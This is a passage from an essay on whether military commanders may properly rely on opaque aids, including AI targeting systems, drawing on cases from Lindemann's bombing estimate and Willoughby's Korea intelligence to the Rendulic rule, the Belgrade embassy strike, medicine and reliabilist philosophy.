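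The Air Ministry did check Lindemann's estimate. Baker (1942), in *Minute, J.W. Baker to Norman Bottomley, 2/4/42*, compared his tonnage with a calculation by Tedder, found little difference, and agreed that 250,000 tons of bombs would be enough to do decisive damage. This agreement gave the estimate some support, but Baker and Lindemann could agree on the tonnage needed while both assuming that there would be enough aircraft to drop it.

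Four days later the air minister, Sir Archibald Sinclair, wrote to Churchill that he found the calculations "simple, clear and convincing", although he added that certain conditions would have to hold before bomber production could reach the necessary scale (Sinclair, 1942, *Minute, Sir Archibald Sinclair to Winston Churchill, 6/4/42*).

Sir Henry Tizard, one of the scientists behind Britain's radar network, objected two weeks later. He told Lindemann that the policy could not be decisive before the middle of 1943 (Tizard, 1942, *Minute, Henry Tizard to Lord Cherwell, 20/4/42*). He assured Sinclair that he did not disagree with the policy itself, but thought it could succeed only on a much larger scale (Tizard, 1942, *Extract from a letter dated 20/4/42, from Sir Henry Tizard*).

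Tizard and Cherwell disagreed less than their quarrel suggests. Tizard was asking whether Britain could drop enough bombs soon enough, and Sinclair, who was not a scientist, had noticed the same weakness. The ministers could not have worked out how many houses a ton of bombs destroys, but they could have asked both scientists how many bombers they expected each month and compared the answers with factory deliveries. By the summer, one scientist's forecast would have looked better than the other's, well before anyone could measure the damage in Germany.

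Personal relationships and Lindemann's reputation also seem to have influenced ministers. The prime minister listened to Lindemann, who had been at odds with Tizard for years. In *Lindemann clashes with the Air Defence Research Committee*, Tizard complained that Churchill, after hearing Lindemann's personal criticisms, had attacked Tizard's committee in writing without first asking for his views. Anyone who knew about the feud could easily have blamed it for Tizard's objections in 1942. Lindemann was also known for challenging official figures. According to the Centre for Scientific Archives (2024), he and his staff had questioned accepted views on the accuracy of British bombing, among other things. An optimistic figure is persuasive, perhaps more than it should be, when it comes from a sceptic of that sort.

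Lindemann's eighteen months ended in the autumn of 1943, and Germany fought on until May 1945. This was consistent with Tizard's doubts about the timing, but it came too late to help a minister who had to decide in April 1942.

### Willoughby's count of the Chinese

In the autumn of 1950, General Douglas MacArthur's forces were advancing through North Korea towards the Yalu River, the border with China. His intelligence chief, Major General Charles Willoughby, was largely responsible for judging whether the Chinese would fight.

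By the middle of October, China had concentrated more than 400,000 troops in Manchuria near the border, according to the US Army's official history. Around the end of the month, Chinese forces ambushed an American cavalry regiment and then disappeared. MacArthur's headquarters counted 34,500 Chinese troops in Korea on 6 November. In late November, as the final advance began, Willoughby estimated that there were between 40,000 and 70,000. *Is This the Worst Intelligence Chief in the US Army's History?* (The Diplomat, 2019) puts the actual number at over 300,000. When the Chinese attacked, MacArthur told Washington that he faced "an entirely new war", according to Korean War Online.

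One explanation is that Willoughby gave MacArthur the number he wanted. An officer serving in Korea accused Willoughby of trying to keep the truth from reaching the levels where someone would have to act on it. Willoughby's underestimate also suited MacArthur's plans, since a small Chinese force gave MacArthur no reason to stop. But Willoughby warned on 10 and 15 November that an all-out attack was possible. On the 16th his section told Washington that the situation might resemble the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45, when a large German counter-attack surprised the Allies. *The Chinese Intervention in Korea, 1950* (Cohen, 1988) opens with that message, which an officer who only wanted to please MacArthur would hardly have sent.

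A newspaper clipping kept by the NSA further complicates the charge. It reported that MacArthur's public statements often completely contradicted Willoughby's confidential reports, and that Washington did not know which to believe. Its examples come from after the disaster, when MacArthur's estimate of Chinese strength rose from a negligible number to about 500,000 within six days and to more than a million two days later. They therefore show little about what he believed in early November.

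Some historians put more of the blame on MacArthur. They think he had enough good intelligence to foresee the Chinese intervention but refused to accept it. O'Shaughnessy (1985) argued in *The Chinese Intervention in Korea* that the command neglected Chinese capabilities when it did not know Chinese intentions, and that the Chinese hid themselves brilliantly. According to The Strategy Bridge's *Failure to Communicate*, Willoughby had very few staff, and the first American unit dedicated to signals intelligence did not reach Korea until December.

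These explanations are compatible, and the evidence doesn't show what Willoughby was thinking. A thin staff and good Chinese concealment could have produced a low count without anyone distorting it. But the count and the warnings supported different conclusions, so MacArthur could take whichever he preferred. If Willoughby had written that the Chinese had 400,000 men within reach, that he had identified only a fraction of them in Korea and that he didn't know where the rest were, he would have left MacArthur much less choice.

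According to Korean War Online's *The Threshold of Victory*, analysts disagreed about China's motives but agreed that it had massed armies along the Yalu. The Army's manual made reporting the enemy's situation and capabilities the intelligence section's main job. MacArthur could have asked, without a specialist's help, how many Chinese troops might be in Korea within a week if Beijing sent them, and whether his advance would survive it.

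### Four conditions for relying on a staff

The argument from precedent depends on the conditions that made it proper to act on opaque results. Eisenhower's weather advice met four of them. He could question the man who brought it, he had rival estimates, someone had scored earlier forecasts, and an officer was accountable for the result. He did not need to understand meteorology for any of these, but each depended on people nearby who did. Whether software could meet these conditions is a separate question. Advice from people can also fail to meet them, and meeting one may make it harder to meet another.

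Questioning the expert is the easiest check to arrange. The useful questions are how sure he is, what has changed since his last report, what would change his mind, and what will happen if he is wrong. Completed staff work allows such questions but treats them as a sign that the paper was not quite good enough. An officer trained that way may learn to write papers that prompt no questions, which does not make them more likely to be right.

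A commander can learn most from rival estimates by looking at where they differ. The dispute between Lindemann and Tizard was mainly about how many bombers Britain would have by a certain date, which ministers could investigate. When rivals agree, he has to ask whether they share data. The three weather centres did, and they all missed the gale of 19 June. Rival estimates also have to reach the person deciding. The CIA wrote its own papers on Chinese intervention, including one for President Truman on 1 November 1950, but papers in Washington did little to challenge the estimate MacArthur had in Tokyo.

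Scoring works best for predictions that are made often and can soon be checked. Eisenhower could have dozens of weather forecasts scored in two months, but China's entry into the Korean War was a single event. For rare events, a commander can score only parts of the estimate, such as the monthly output of bombers or the number of enemy units that prisoners later confirm. The test cases should also be as difficult as the real one, but the forecasts in May 1944 were easier than the one for D-Day.

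An officer who answers for his estimate has a reason to take care over it, and the commander knows whom to replace if it is wrong. While the D-Day forecasters waited to see Monday's weather, they asked one another whether they might be shot at dawn on Wednesday. But an officer usually answers to the commander, who may not welcome bad news and may protect a man who brings him good news. After the retreat in Korea, MacArthur kept Willoughby despite hints that he should replace him. Stagg came from the Met Office and returned to it after the war, so his career depended less on telling Eisenhower what he wanted to hear.

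## When does the law excuse a commander who relied on wrong information?

A criminal court judges a commander by what he believed when he gave the order and whether the information within his reach justified that belief, so he can be badly wrong and still be innocent. This is more lenient than the US Army's rule in 1940, which held a commander answerable to his superior for every mistake his staff made. The legal protection comes largely from the trial of a German general after the Second World War, and anyone who wants to extend commanders' reliance on others to AI can point to it.

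### A general who feared an attack that never came

In autumn 1944 Lothar Rendulic commanded the German 20th Mountain Army in Lapland. Finland, until then Germany's ally, made a separate peace with Russia on 3 September and told German troops to leave within fourteen days. Two of his three corps needed three months to fight their way out over about 1,000 kilometres of poor roads. In mid-October Germany recalled his four best divisions, cutting his strength by about half. As his army retreated through the Norwegian province of Finnmark, it removed the inhabitants and destroyed the houses, bridges and ports. The Russians did not follow in the strength he had expected.

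An American tribunal at Nuremberg tried Rendulic in what became known as the Hostages case. The Hague Regulations of 1907 allowed an army to destroy enemy property only where the necessities of war urgently required it. According to the judgment in the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949), the judges accepted that, in hindsight, there might well have been no such necessity, but thought they had to decide only whether he had acted "within the limits of honest judgment" on the conditions of the time. He knew that the Russians had ships and usable roads, but he knew little of their intentions, and cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible. The judges acquitted him of the destruction. They convicted him of other crimes, for which he received 20 years, according to the Jewish Virtual Library.

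The same judges were much less forgiving of generals who pleaded ignorance. Wilhelm List, who had commanded German forces in south-eastern Europe, had received reports of thousands of unlawful reprisal killings. The judges ruled that a commander could not excuse himself by saying he had not read such reports. If a report was plainly incomplete, he had to ask for another, and his failure to ask was no defence. The ruling concerned crimes in occupied territory rather than the choice of targets, but its principle limits what Rendulic's acquittal can excuse. The acquittal helps a commander who had no way to learn more, whereas List could have learned of the killings by reading the reports he had received.

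Lawyers now call the refusal to judge by hindsight the Rendulic rule. In *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (Lieber Institute, 2023), the legal scholar Nobuo Hayashi wrote that the judges had offered little legal authority for the rule, but that states have since written it into their military manuals, and treaties implicitly allow for it. He also reported that a mistake must be objectively reasonable as well as honest. A commander who sincerely believes a bad report therefore does not meet this standard if he erred because he failed to check the available information.

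### How much checking the law requires

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States never ratified the Protocol, but Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, argued that the duty to verify was already law before the Protocol.

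Quéguiner, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, explained that the duty requires an army to always use the most effective means reasonably available to it. The army does not have to be right or own the most advanced reconnaissance equipment. A commander who is in doubt must get more information before he attacks, and a raid launched on mere suspicion is unlawful.

In 2003, American forces in Iraq attacked buildings where they believed, partly from tracing satellite telephones, that senior Iraqi leaders were present. Quéguiner doubted that such tracing was enough. A trace locates a telephone, which its owner may have passed to someone else. The Admiralty made a similar mistake before Jutland when it took the position of a call sign for the position of a flagship. Under Article 57, a commander can fairly be expected to ask what a method locates, even if he cannot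 follow how it works.

What is feasible also depends on how much time the commander has. Quéguiner cited an account of the Iraq war according to which the Americans generally assessed the danger to civilians well for strikes planned in advance, but poorly for targets that appeared suddenly. He accepted that such targets call for a faster procedure with criteria set beforehand, provided it leaves room for practical precautions.

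The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a court set up by the United Nations, set out a reasonable-person test in *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003). For most of 1992 to 1994, Galić had commanded the Bosnian Serb corps that besieged Sarajevo. An attack on a military target is disproportionate if the attacker should have expected harm to civilians that was excessive compared with the military advantage. To decide this, the judges asked whether a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the information he had, could have expected such harm.

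The judges found that Galić had waged a campaign of sniping and shelling to terrorise civilians, so he had not simply been misled by bad information, and they sentenced him to 20 years. But they also explained what state of mind makes an attack on civilians a crime, which matters for commanders who make honest mistakes. The attacker must be at least reckless, meaning that he accepts the possibility that the victims are civilians without being certain of it, and mere negligence is not enough.

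A commander who takes reasonable care and is still wrong has not broken any rule. A careless commander may have violated Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, and his state may be held responsible, but he will not usually have committed a war crime. To convict him, a prosecutor has to show that he knew of the risk and went ahead anyway, which is hard if nobody told him about it.

### The wrong building in Belgrade

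On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese citizens and injuring about 15 other people. A committee set up by the ICTY's prosecutor to review the campaign examined the bombing in its *Final Report to the Prosecutor* (2000).

The intended target was the headquarters of the Yugoslav Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which the CIA considered a lawful target because it bought equipment for the military. In April, staff preparing the mission looked for its street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, on three maps, two local commercial ones and one that the US government had produced in 1997. None showed the directorate or the correct location of the embassy. An intelligence officer then estimated the directorate's position with land-navigation techniques meant for locating distant or inaccessible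 points, and mistakenly picked out the embassy. These techniques give only an approximate location, which isn't precise enough for aiming a bomb at one building in a city.

Several people then reviewed the target without catching the mistake. They checked the coordinates on the target sheet against a database, but the two agreed because an analyst had put the same location into the database. No military or intelligence database used for the review held the embassy's correct address. The reviewers were like the gunners who compute their firing data twice from the same wrong report of the target's location. Thomas Pickering, a senior American diplomat, later explained that nobody who might have recognised the building was consulted.

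Very late in the process, another intelligence officer suspected that the location was wrong and tried to raise the matter, but his concern never reached the senior managers who could have stopped the strike. Doubts about Curveball similarly failed to reach policymakers a few years later.

The committee concluded that the aircrew was not responsible for being given the wrong target. It also considered it "inappropriate" to try to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. It advised against an investigation. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, reported that the prosecutor, Carla del Ponte, told the UN Security Council there was "no basis" for investigating NATO's air war.

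This is a weaker precedent than a judgment. Schwabach pointed out in *NATO's War in Kosovo and the Final Report to the Prosecutor* that a prosecutor's office does not make law, although its actions may indicate where the law is going. The committee worked almost entirely from public documents, tended to assume that NATO governments' explanations were honest, and did not interview anyone who had directed or flown the missions. When the prosecutor's office sent NATO questions about specific incidents, NATO replied in general terms. The finding that the leaders had received wrong information therefore rests on the American government's own account.

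### Who paid for the mistake

After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the CIA dismissed one intelligence officer and reprimanded six senior managers. The United States apologised and agreed to pay $28 million to the Chinese government and $4.5 million to the victims and their families. Quéguiner wrote that each link in a chain of targeting decisions has its own level of liability, and that intelligence services are responsible for unreliable information. In this case the consequences were disciplinary and financial, and no international court tried anybody. The officer who located the building had used a bad method, but nothing in the committee's account suggests he realised the target might be an embassy, so he would hardly have met the committee's standard of intention or recklessness.

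Perhaps that is the right result. Prison would be a harsh punishment for a mistake with a map, and the people who reviewed his work might each have missed it in good faith. But the leaders were safe from blame partly because a subordinate's doubt never reached them. If it had, they would have had to check the location or cancel the strike. A headquarters that is bad at passing doubts upwards therefore protects its senior officers from prosecution. The law still gives them a reason to prevent this, because the committee held that a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets. A commander who knew that his system blocked warnings and didn't fix it would have a much weaker excuse than the leaders of 1999.

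The committee reasoned that a small number of failures does not necessarily make precautions inadequate if they work in a very high percentage of cases. This would suit a system that nobody can explain but that is usually right. However, it doesn't account for how many targets the system produces. According to the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Israeli officials credited their Gospel system with raising the number of targets found in Gaza from 50 a year to more than 100 a day. If one target in a hundred were a mistake and the army struck them all, it would hit a wrong target every two years at the old rate and one every day at the new rate.

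### Systems that arrive already approved

A commander who uses software also relies on whoever decided it was fit to use. States are supposed to review weapons for legality before acquiring them, and commanders have traditionally been able to assume that what they are issued is lawful. William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, thought the same should hold for AI, including decision-support systems, in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026). In Boothby's view, a commander may assume that such a system is lawful to use, whether or not it is explained, within the limits set by the reviewers and the state's instructions for its use.

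Reviewers normally consider a weapon only in the circumstances for which the state intends it, so a commander needs new legal advice if those circumstances change. He also needs to know the limits on its use. A warning about "very long" run times, like the one Patriot users received before Dhahran, is not enough, because a commander can stay within a limit only if someone has written it down in terms he can check.

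The assumption also covers only the system, while Article 57 applies to each attack. A soldier may assume that his rifle is a lawful weapon, but he still has to decide whether the person in front of him is a lawful target. Similarly, a commander may consult a certified targeting program, but he must still do what is feasible to verify its recommendations.

Boothby asked whether good test results can stand in for an explanation. A system might reach the right answers in tests for the wrong reasons, then apply the same reasoning in operations with disastrous results. He proposed treating trustworthiness as a matter of degree, with states setting a threshold for each use. A decision to launch a nuclear weapon might need ten out of ten. Testers would have to reproduce the kinds of data and tasks the system will meet. They would also need a complete list of what could make it go wrong, from enemy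 hacking to a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Without an explanation of how the system works, they could not be sure the list was complete.

He also addressed the reply that people make mistakes too. He suggested that others can find out what went wrong when a person makes an error and learn from it, but that this may not be possible in time, or at all, with an AI. The embassy case partly supports him, because investigators could identify the officer's technique and explain why it was unsuitable. However, they also found errors in maps and databases, which would have been just as easy to find if a program had been reading them.

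### Do the existing rules fit?

Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, thinks they fit badly. In *Targeting in the Black Box*, he argues that each main rule of targeting assumes a commander who understands why he is attacking. He is concerned with neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand. Even their designers cannot explain in human terms how they get from data to answer.

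Sullivan concedes that such systems may be better than people at telling soldiers from civilians in ordinary cases. He is more worried about civilians who lose their protection by taking part in the fighting. In those cases the law expects an honest determination from all the relevant facts, which a commander can hardly make if he does not know which facts produced the recommendation. Proportionality is even harder to judge, because it means weighing civilian lives against a military advantage that changes with the campaign. Germany has said that "no abstract calculations" of that advantage are possible. On precautions, Sullivan argues that it is difficult to verify a target without knowing what information the system used to identify it and how it weighed that information.

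To verify a target, a commander does not always need everything Sullivan asks for. The aircraft sent to photograph Essay confirmed the target for people who knew nothing of the German message. In Belgrade, anyone who had visited the embassy could have corrected the error without hearing how the officer had worked out the location. An explanation makes checking quicker, since a reviewer who was told the position was only approximate would have known what to doubt. But if there is time to check the target independently, a commander can satisfy Article 57 without one.

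His objection on proportionality is stronger. When a program estimates how many civilians are in a building, the commander still decides whether the attack is worth their lives, much as Eisenhower, given a forecast, still had to decide whether to sail. But if the program does the weighing and reports only that the attack is proportionate, the commander has not made the judgement the rule requires, even if the program has a good test record.

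Under the Galić test, a commander must make reasonable use of the information available to him. If he doesn't open the photographs behind a software recommendation, he has probably failed that test, but if the software cannot show him any evidence, he has less information to neglect. Armies could therefore lower the standard by buying more opaque systems. The best answer is to judge the commander, and the state, on the earlier choice to rely on a system that left no time or means to check it. Courts could do that under the existing duties, but they do not do so with software in the cases discussed here.

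### An approval that may not be a decision

The argument from precedent claims that commanders acted *properly* when they relied on things they could not check. The law of war supports a weaker claim, that they were often not criminals for doing so. Suppose an officer has a few seconds for each recommendation from a system with an excellent record, and he approves them all. A court might well find his belief about each target honest and reasonable. He would have approved whatever appeared on the screen, but the court would not have to decide whether he had exercised any judgement of his own.

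Something like this may have happened in the Rendulic case. According to the historians whose work Hayashi summarised, Rendulic thought some destruction was necessary but not the devastation of the whole region, and he and his senior officers saw it as a distraction from their retreat. The idea came from Josef Terboven, the Nazi commissioner who ruled occupied Norway, for largely political reasons. Hitler approved it on 28 October 1944, and Rendulic issued his orders the next day. In 1947 Rendulic told Norwegian interrogators that the destruction had not appeared necessary and that he could have avoided some of it, but the American prosecutors never put that interrogation before the tribunal. The judges acquitted him because they accepted that he had made an honest military judgement, although he may mostly have been carrying out a decision made by others.

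## What is the case that AI is just another opaque aid?

A court can acquit a commander without deciding whether he judged well, so an acquittal does not show that he was right to rely on something he could not check. Defenders of opaque AI have better support from medicine, the philosophy of science and writing on the ethics of war, and this support bears on different premises of the argument from precedent.

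The argument starts from cases in which commanders properly acted on results that were opaque to them. Opponents can cite failures such as Curveball, Willoughby's count of the Chinese and the Patriot battery at Dhahran. A defender can concede all three, because the argument needs only some cases in which relying on the result was the right decision. Eisenhower's reliance on the D-Day forecast is one, since nobody thinks he should have learned meteorology first. But the weather that day was partly luck, so the defender must also explain what made the reliance proper without appealing to the outcome. Most of the dispute is about that explanation.

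### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Defenders hold that the commander did not need to see how a result came about. An opponent can accept this and reply that somebody else usually understood it. Hut 3 knew why Lessay was the wrong target, and the Mark 1's makers knew where its approximations broke down. Perhaps the commander was relying on their understanding, and nobody has that understanding of some AI systems. To answer this, a defender needs cases in which people properly relied on something that nobody understood.

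Medicine relies on many opaque aids. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. Patients have taken lithium to steady their moods for half a century, and researchers are still unsure why it helps. Doctors can rely on such drugs because experience, and now randomised trials, show that patients benefit.

Explanations have sometimes led doctors badly astray. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false. Researchers also had reasons to expect that high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A would protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped a trial of the supplements early because the people taking them were getting more cancer and dying at a higher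 rate than those who were not.

Some writers on medical AI conclude that a hospital should prefer the more accurate system even if nobody can explain it, since an explanation does not help a patient whose disease the system has missed. Their critics often cite a neural network that estimated which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as safer than others. Asthmatics did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved them. A doctor who sent an asthmatic home because of the low score could have killed him. The researchers preferred a less accurate model whose workings they could see and correct.

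Defenders of opaque systems reply that the network correctly predicted who would die under normal care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed care. They would use each system only for the exact decision it was tested for. They would also test it on several sets of data, run trials against the best existing practice and keep checking its accuracy in use.

That answers the critics, but it makes the comparison less useful to an army. A hospital can follow up its patients and count who survived, but after an air strike nobody may ever establish who was in the building. A commander who cites aspirin therefore has to show that somebody has tested his system about as well as trials test a drug, or that some other check makes up for the lack of testing. The dispute also continues within medicine. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial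 Intelligence explainability* found a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

### Reliability without insight

Medicine has examples of reliance on opaque aids, and philosophers have tried to explain why such reliance can be reasonable. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, applied this view to computer simulations and called it "computational reliabilism".

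Someone who knows a computer's circuits could justify every step it takes to print "hello world". A large simulation takes far more steps than anyone could follow and check. If scientists had to check every step, they could not justifiably believe the results of any such simulation. Durán and Formanek argued that scientists may believe the results if they have good evidence that the process is reliable, and they named four sources of such evidence.

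The first source is verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly performs the calculation its designers intended, and validation compares its results with the world. The second source, robustness analysis, tests whether a result holds when the model that produced it is changed. The other two are the method's history of successes and failures, and the knowledge of experts who build and use the simulations. Much of this would have been familiar to the Bureau of Ordnance, whose crews ran problems with known answers, and to Squadron Leader Robinson, who scored the D-Day forecasters.

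In a later work, *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán extended the view to machine learning but ruled out one tempting shortcut. Durán discussed a neural network that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, had trained to tell criminals from other people by their faces, using more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of them of people with no convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a program separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and trained it again, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had found a real difference between the two original sets of photographs.

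Durán thought there was still no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal because of his face. Besides being accurate, a program has to fit with what experts know about the subject, and other people competent to judge have to be able to accept or reject its results. A targeting program could fail in the same way. If most of its training pictures of enemy vehicles came from one drone and most of its pictures of civilian vehicles came from another, it might score very well by learning to tell the cameras apart.

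For Durán, a reliable program is one that would usually be right over an appropriate range of cases, and a good record is not enough to show this. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* describes his approach as "frequentist", which suggests that he gives more weight to observed results. A commander needs the stricter reading. A Patriot battery that had tracked every target during its first eight hours would have had a perfect record, but it would still have been useless against a Scud after a hundred hours.

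Durán's best example, a comparison of algorithms with the microscope, also leaves some room for the opponent. People trust the microscope partly because its makers used the laws of optics to build and calibrate it. That is evidence of reliability, but it is also insight into how the instrument works. Reliabilism therefore shows that a user can do without insight when he has enough other evidence, but not that the other evidence will be as good if nobody has any insight.

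Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science*, raised a different difficulty. Some philosophers, including Durán and Formanek, explain how people can rely on opaque machines, and others explain who counts as the agent when people depend on machines, but Koskinen found that none did both. An army needs both, because someone has to answer for the result. A partial reply is that the people involved have duties. According to *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, which builds on computational reliabilism, when an error could have serious moral and legal consequences, they have to assess whether the system deserves their trust and cannot simply assume that its results are correct.

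### The dog and its handler

The argument from precedent also requires that AI can meet conditions like those the older aids met. The philosopher Nathan Wood makes the most direct case for this in the military setting in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024). He argues that explanations mostly help the people who design a system or find out why it went wrong. The soldier who uses it needs to predict when it will work, and he can often learn that without knowing why it does.

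Wood thought explanations were worthless during an unsupervised weapon's mission, because nobody is there to read them. A list, drawn up beforehand, of the factors that might affect the weapon's decision would not help much either. The weapon may meet its target from any angle, in any light and at any temperature, so a complete list would be too long to use, and a short one would leave out things that matter.

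When a person does supervise the system, a bad explanation can make him overconfident. Wood borrowed an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a program had to identify a picture of a dog. One heat map marked the parts of the picture that counted as evidence for a Siberian husky. Another marked the evidence for a transverse flute, and the two maps looked remarkably similar. An operator who saw only the husky map might think the program had good reasons for its answer. If the system had also performed well for weeks, he might stop checking its reasons.

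Wood also worried that the people who assign operators might assume that anyone who could read a system's explanations could run it, or that training on one system would be enough for another. Explainability could then become a "check box" that let an army use a system without anyone who really knew it.

Wood's alternative is the relationship between a combat dog and its handler. A dog cannot explain its reasons, but armies have long used dogs because a handler who has trained with one can usually tell what it will do. The handler also learns when the dog is likely to misbehave and can avoid those situations. An animal psychologist may know more about why dogs act as they do, but would probably be worse at predicting this particular dog. Wood says his own dog, Buddy, has at least six kinds of sniffing, one of which means that he knows there is food nearby and hopes to find it before Wood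 does. Wood could describe this sniffing as faster and more frantic than the others, but that would not help a stranger who doesn't know the others.

Wood therefore wants each opaque military system, or small group of systems, to have a dedicated handler who ideally trains alongside it. This is more demanding than it may seem, because a handler gets to know his dog over a long time, while an update could change a program's behaviour overnight. The commander who approves a strike at headquarters also isn't usually the handler, so he would have to rely on the handler's judgement, much as a captain relied on the experienced man who could hear that something was wrong with the Mark 1. Wood admits that dogs and machines differ in many ways, and he leaves out systems that keep learning after deployment.

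Wood's argument depends on two other assumptions. The first is that armies and manufacturers act in good faith, which includes reviewing new weapons for legality and looking hard for their faults. The second is that they choose conservative targeting settings, so that a system is more likely to miss a real target than to attack a wrong one. Without these assumptions, a system could be entirely predictable and still be unacceptable, because its handler would know that it was going to hit civilians. Anyone who cites Wood's conclusion to support a particular system has to show that its owner has met both.

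Wood's example of a failure is the American cruiser *Vincennes*, whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 civilians. He blames overconfidence in the ship's combat system and a poor interface between the crew and the machine, and he points out that engineers could have explained how the system worked. The case supports his view that explainability is not enough. It is weaker evidence on whether people can safely do without explainability, because the designers understood the system.

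### One standard for people and machines

A defender can also ask why a commander should expect more from a program than from a member of his staff. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018) that many proposals for regulating AI apply a double standard. A loan officer may be influenced in the first few seconds by an applicant's haircut, then turn him down for a respectable financial reason that the officer himself may believe. People's brains are largely black boxes too, but nobody requires a judge to explain a decision by describing his neurons.

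People normally want an action explained in terms of beliefs and purposes. If Mary stays at home on Saturday, it is enough to know that she spent too much last week and is saving for a house. Good explanations of this kind are selective and usually explain why one thing happened rather than another. A commander, for example, might want to know why the program chose this building rather than the one next door. Zerilli and colleagues thought that such explanations should suffice for algorithms, and that developers could already supply some for neural networks.

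In 2018 a House of Lords committee rejected any AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues objected to demands like this, arguing that the people now making such decisions could not meet that standard and that society might lose better decisions by insisting on it.

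Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* attacks their reasoning, which it reduces to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. This conclusion is somewhat stronger than their paper as a whole, which supported a legal right to an explanation and doubted only that the right should cover a program's inner workings. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* defends the double standard and describes two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet a higher standard than people. The dispute depends partly on how good human reasons are.

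People seem to apply different standards. In three experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues (2022), participants demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young (2022), who reported the work for the British Psychological Society, the researchers attribute this to people's mistaken belief that they understand how others decide. Even if the researchers are right, that would not settle whether armies should apply a double standard.

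Armed forces have long held people and machines to different standards, for sensible reasons. The US Navy set test problems for the Mark 1 and not for its staff officers, but a commander could question a staff officer and replace him. Each was checked in a way that suited it. The argument that AI is held to a double standard works well against someone who would reject a system only because he can't see inside it, but it doesn't justify relying on a system that has passed neither kind of check.

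### Control before launch, and advice that comes first

Some critics of weapons that choose and attack targets without supervision think that meaningful human control requires a person to direct or oversee each attack. Wood (2026) replied that soldiers control such a weapon mainly through the limits they set before they release it, and that the critics' standard would also rule out many missile defences that armies have used for decades.

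Wood imagined an anti-tank weapon that senses targets by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites, or use it at night in farming country, when enemy tanks may be around but tractors probably won't be. He can also limit how far and how long it flies, and require matching readings from several sensors before it attacks. If it still hits a bulldozer, Wood holds that the commander was in control and is responsible for the risk he took, like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building without being certain who is inside.

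This fits the older cases well, since a captain could use the Mark 1's listed limits in much the same way. But Wood called the anti-tank weapon "will-extending", because a person uses it to achieve what he has already decided he wants, whereas decision-support systems are often "will-offloading". The program gives its recommendation before the person has formed a view, which shapes everything he thinks afterwards, and if he trusts it more than himself he may approve whatever it proposes. Wood called this a difference in kind, meaning that the person has stopped deciding, though he allowed that good design and training could prevent it.

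Some philosophers, including Fritz and Ross, whom Wood cites, think people should sometimes defer to a machine that judges better than they do. In an invented example, a system recommends 100 strikes, and 5 of the targets are wrong. An officer who approves them all makes 5 mistakes. Another officer reviews each recommendation and rejects 3 of the wrong targets, but also 10 of the 95 right ones. He makes 12 mistakes, 2 wrong strikes and 10 missed targets. He should have deferred if all mistakes count equally, but a wrong strike is worse than a missed target because it may kill people who have no part in the war. His review prevented 3 wrong strikes but caused 10 missed targets, so it was worthwhile if one wrong strike is worse than about 3.3 missed targets.

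Wood's complaint also applies to some human advice, since Lerch's doctrine of completed staff work put the recommendation first too. A defender could say that Wood has found a fault in staff work generally, in which case the remedy may be general too. The D-Day planners had decided what wind and tide they needed before Stagg gave them his forecast. A commander who writes down what would justify an attack before looking at the screen is in a similar position.

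### Acceptance without its conditions

Past trust in opaque aids is not enough to justify trusting an AI program. People often shorten the precedents to the argument that generals trusted Ultra, doctors trusted aspirin and handlers trusted their dogs, so commanders may trust this program. The same reasoning would justify reliance on things that nobody should have relied on. It would have justified policymakers' trust in Curveball's reports, which they accepted without seeing how they had come about, and it would justify a police force that arrested people on the strength of Wu and Zhang's network.

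People accepted the earlier opaque aids under conditions that the short version of this argument omits. Ultra came with the rule about reconnaissance. Trials test a drug for a particular illness, and a good result is little evidence that it will cure a different one. A handler works with a dog he knows. Anyone who applies the same conclusion to AI has to show that these conditions also hold, or what replaces them.

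The defenders' best reply is to concede that past reliance does not justify relying on AI, and to keep a narrower claim, that being unable to see inside something has never been enough by itself to make relying on it improper. The narrower claim still matters because the House of Lords committee's rule would exclude a system on that ground alone, however well it had done in trials. Defenders can also fairly ask opponents why they accept lithium and combat dogs.

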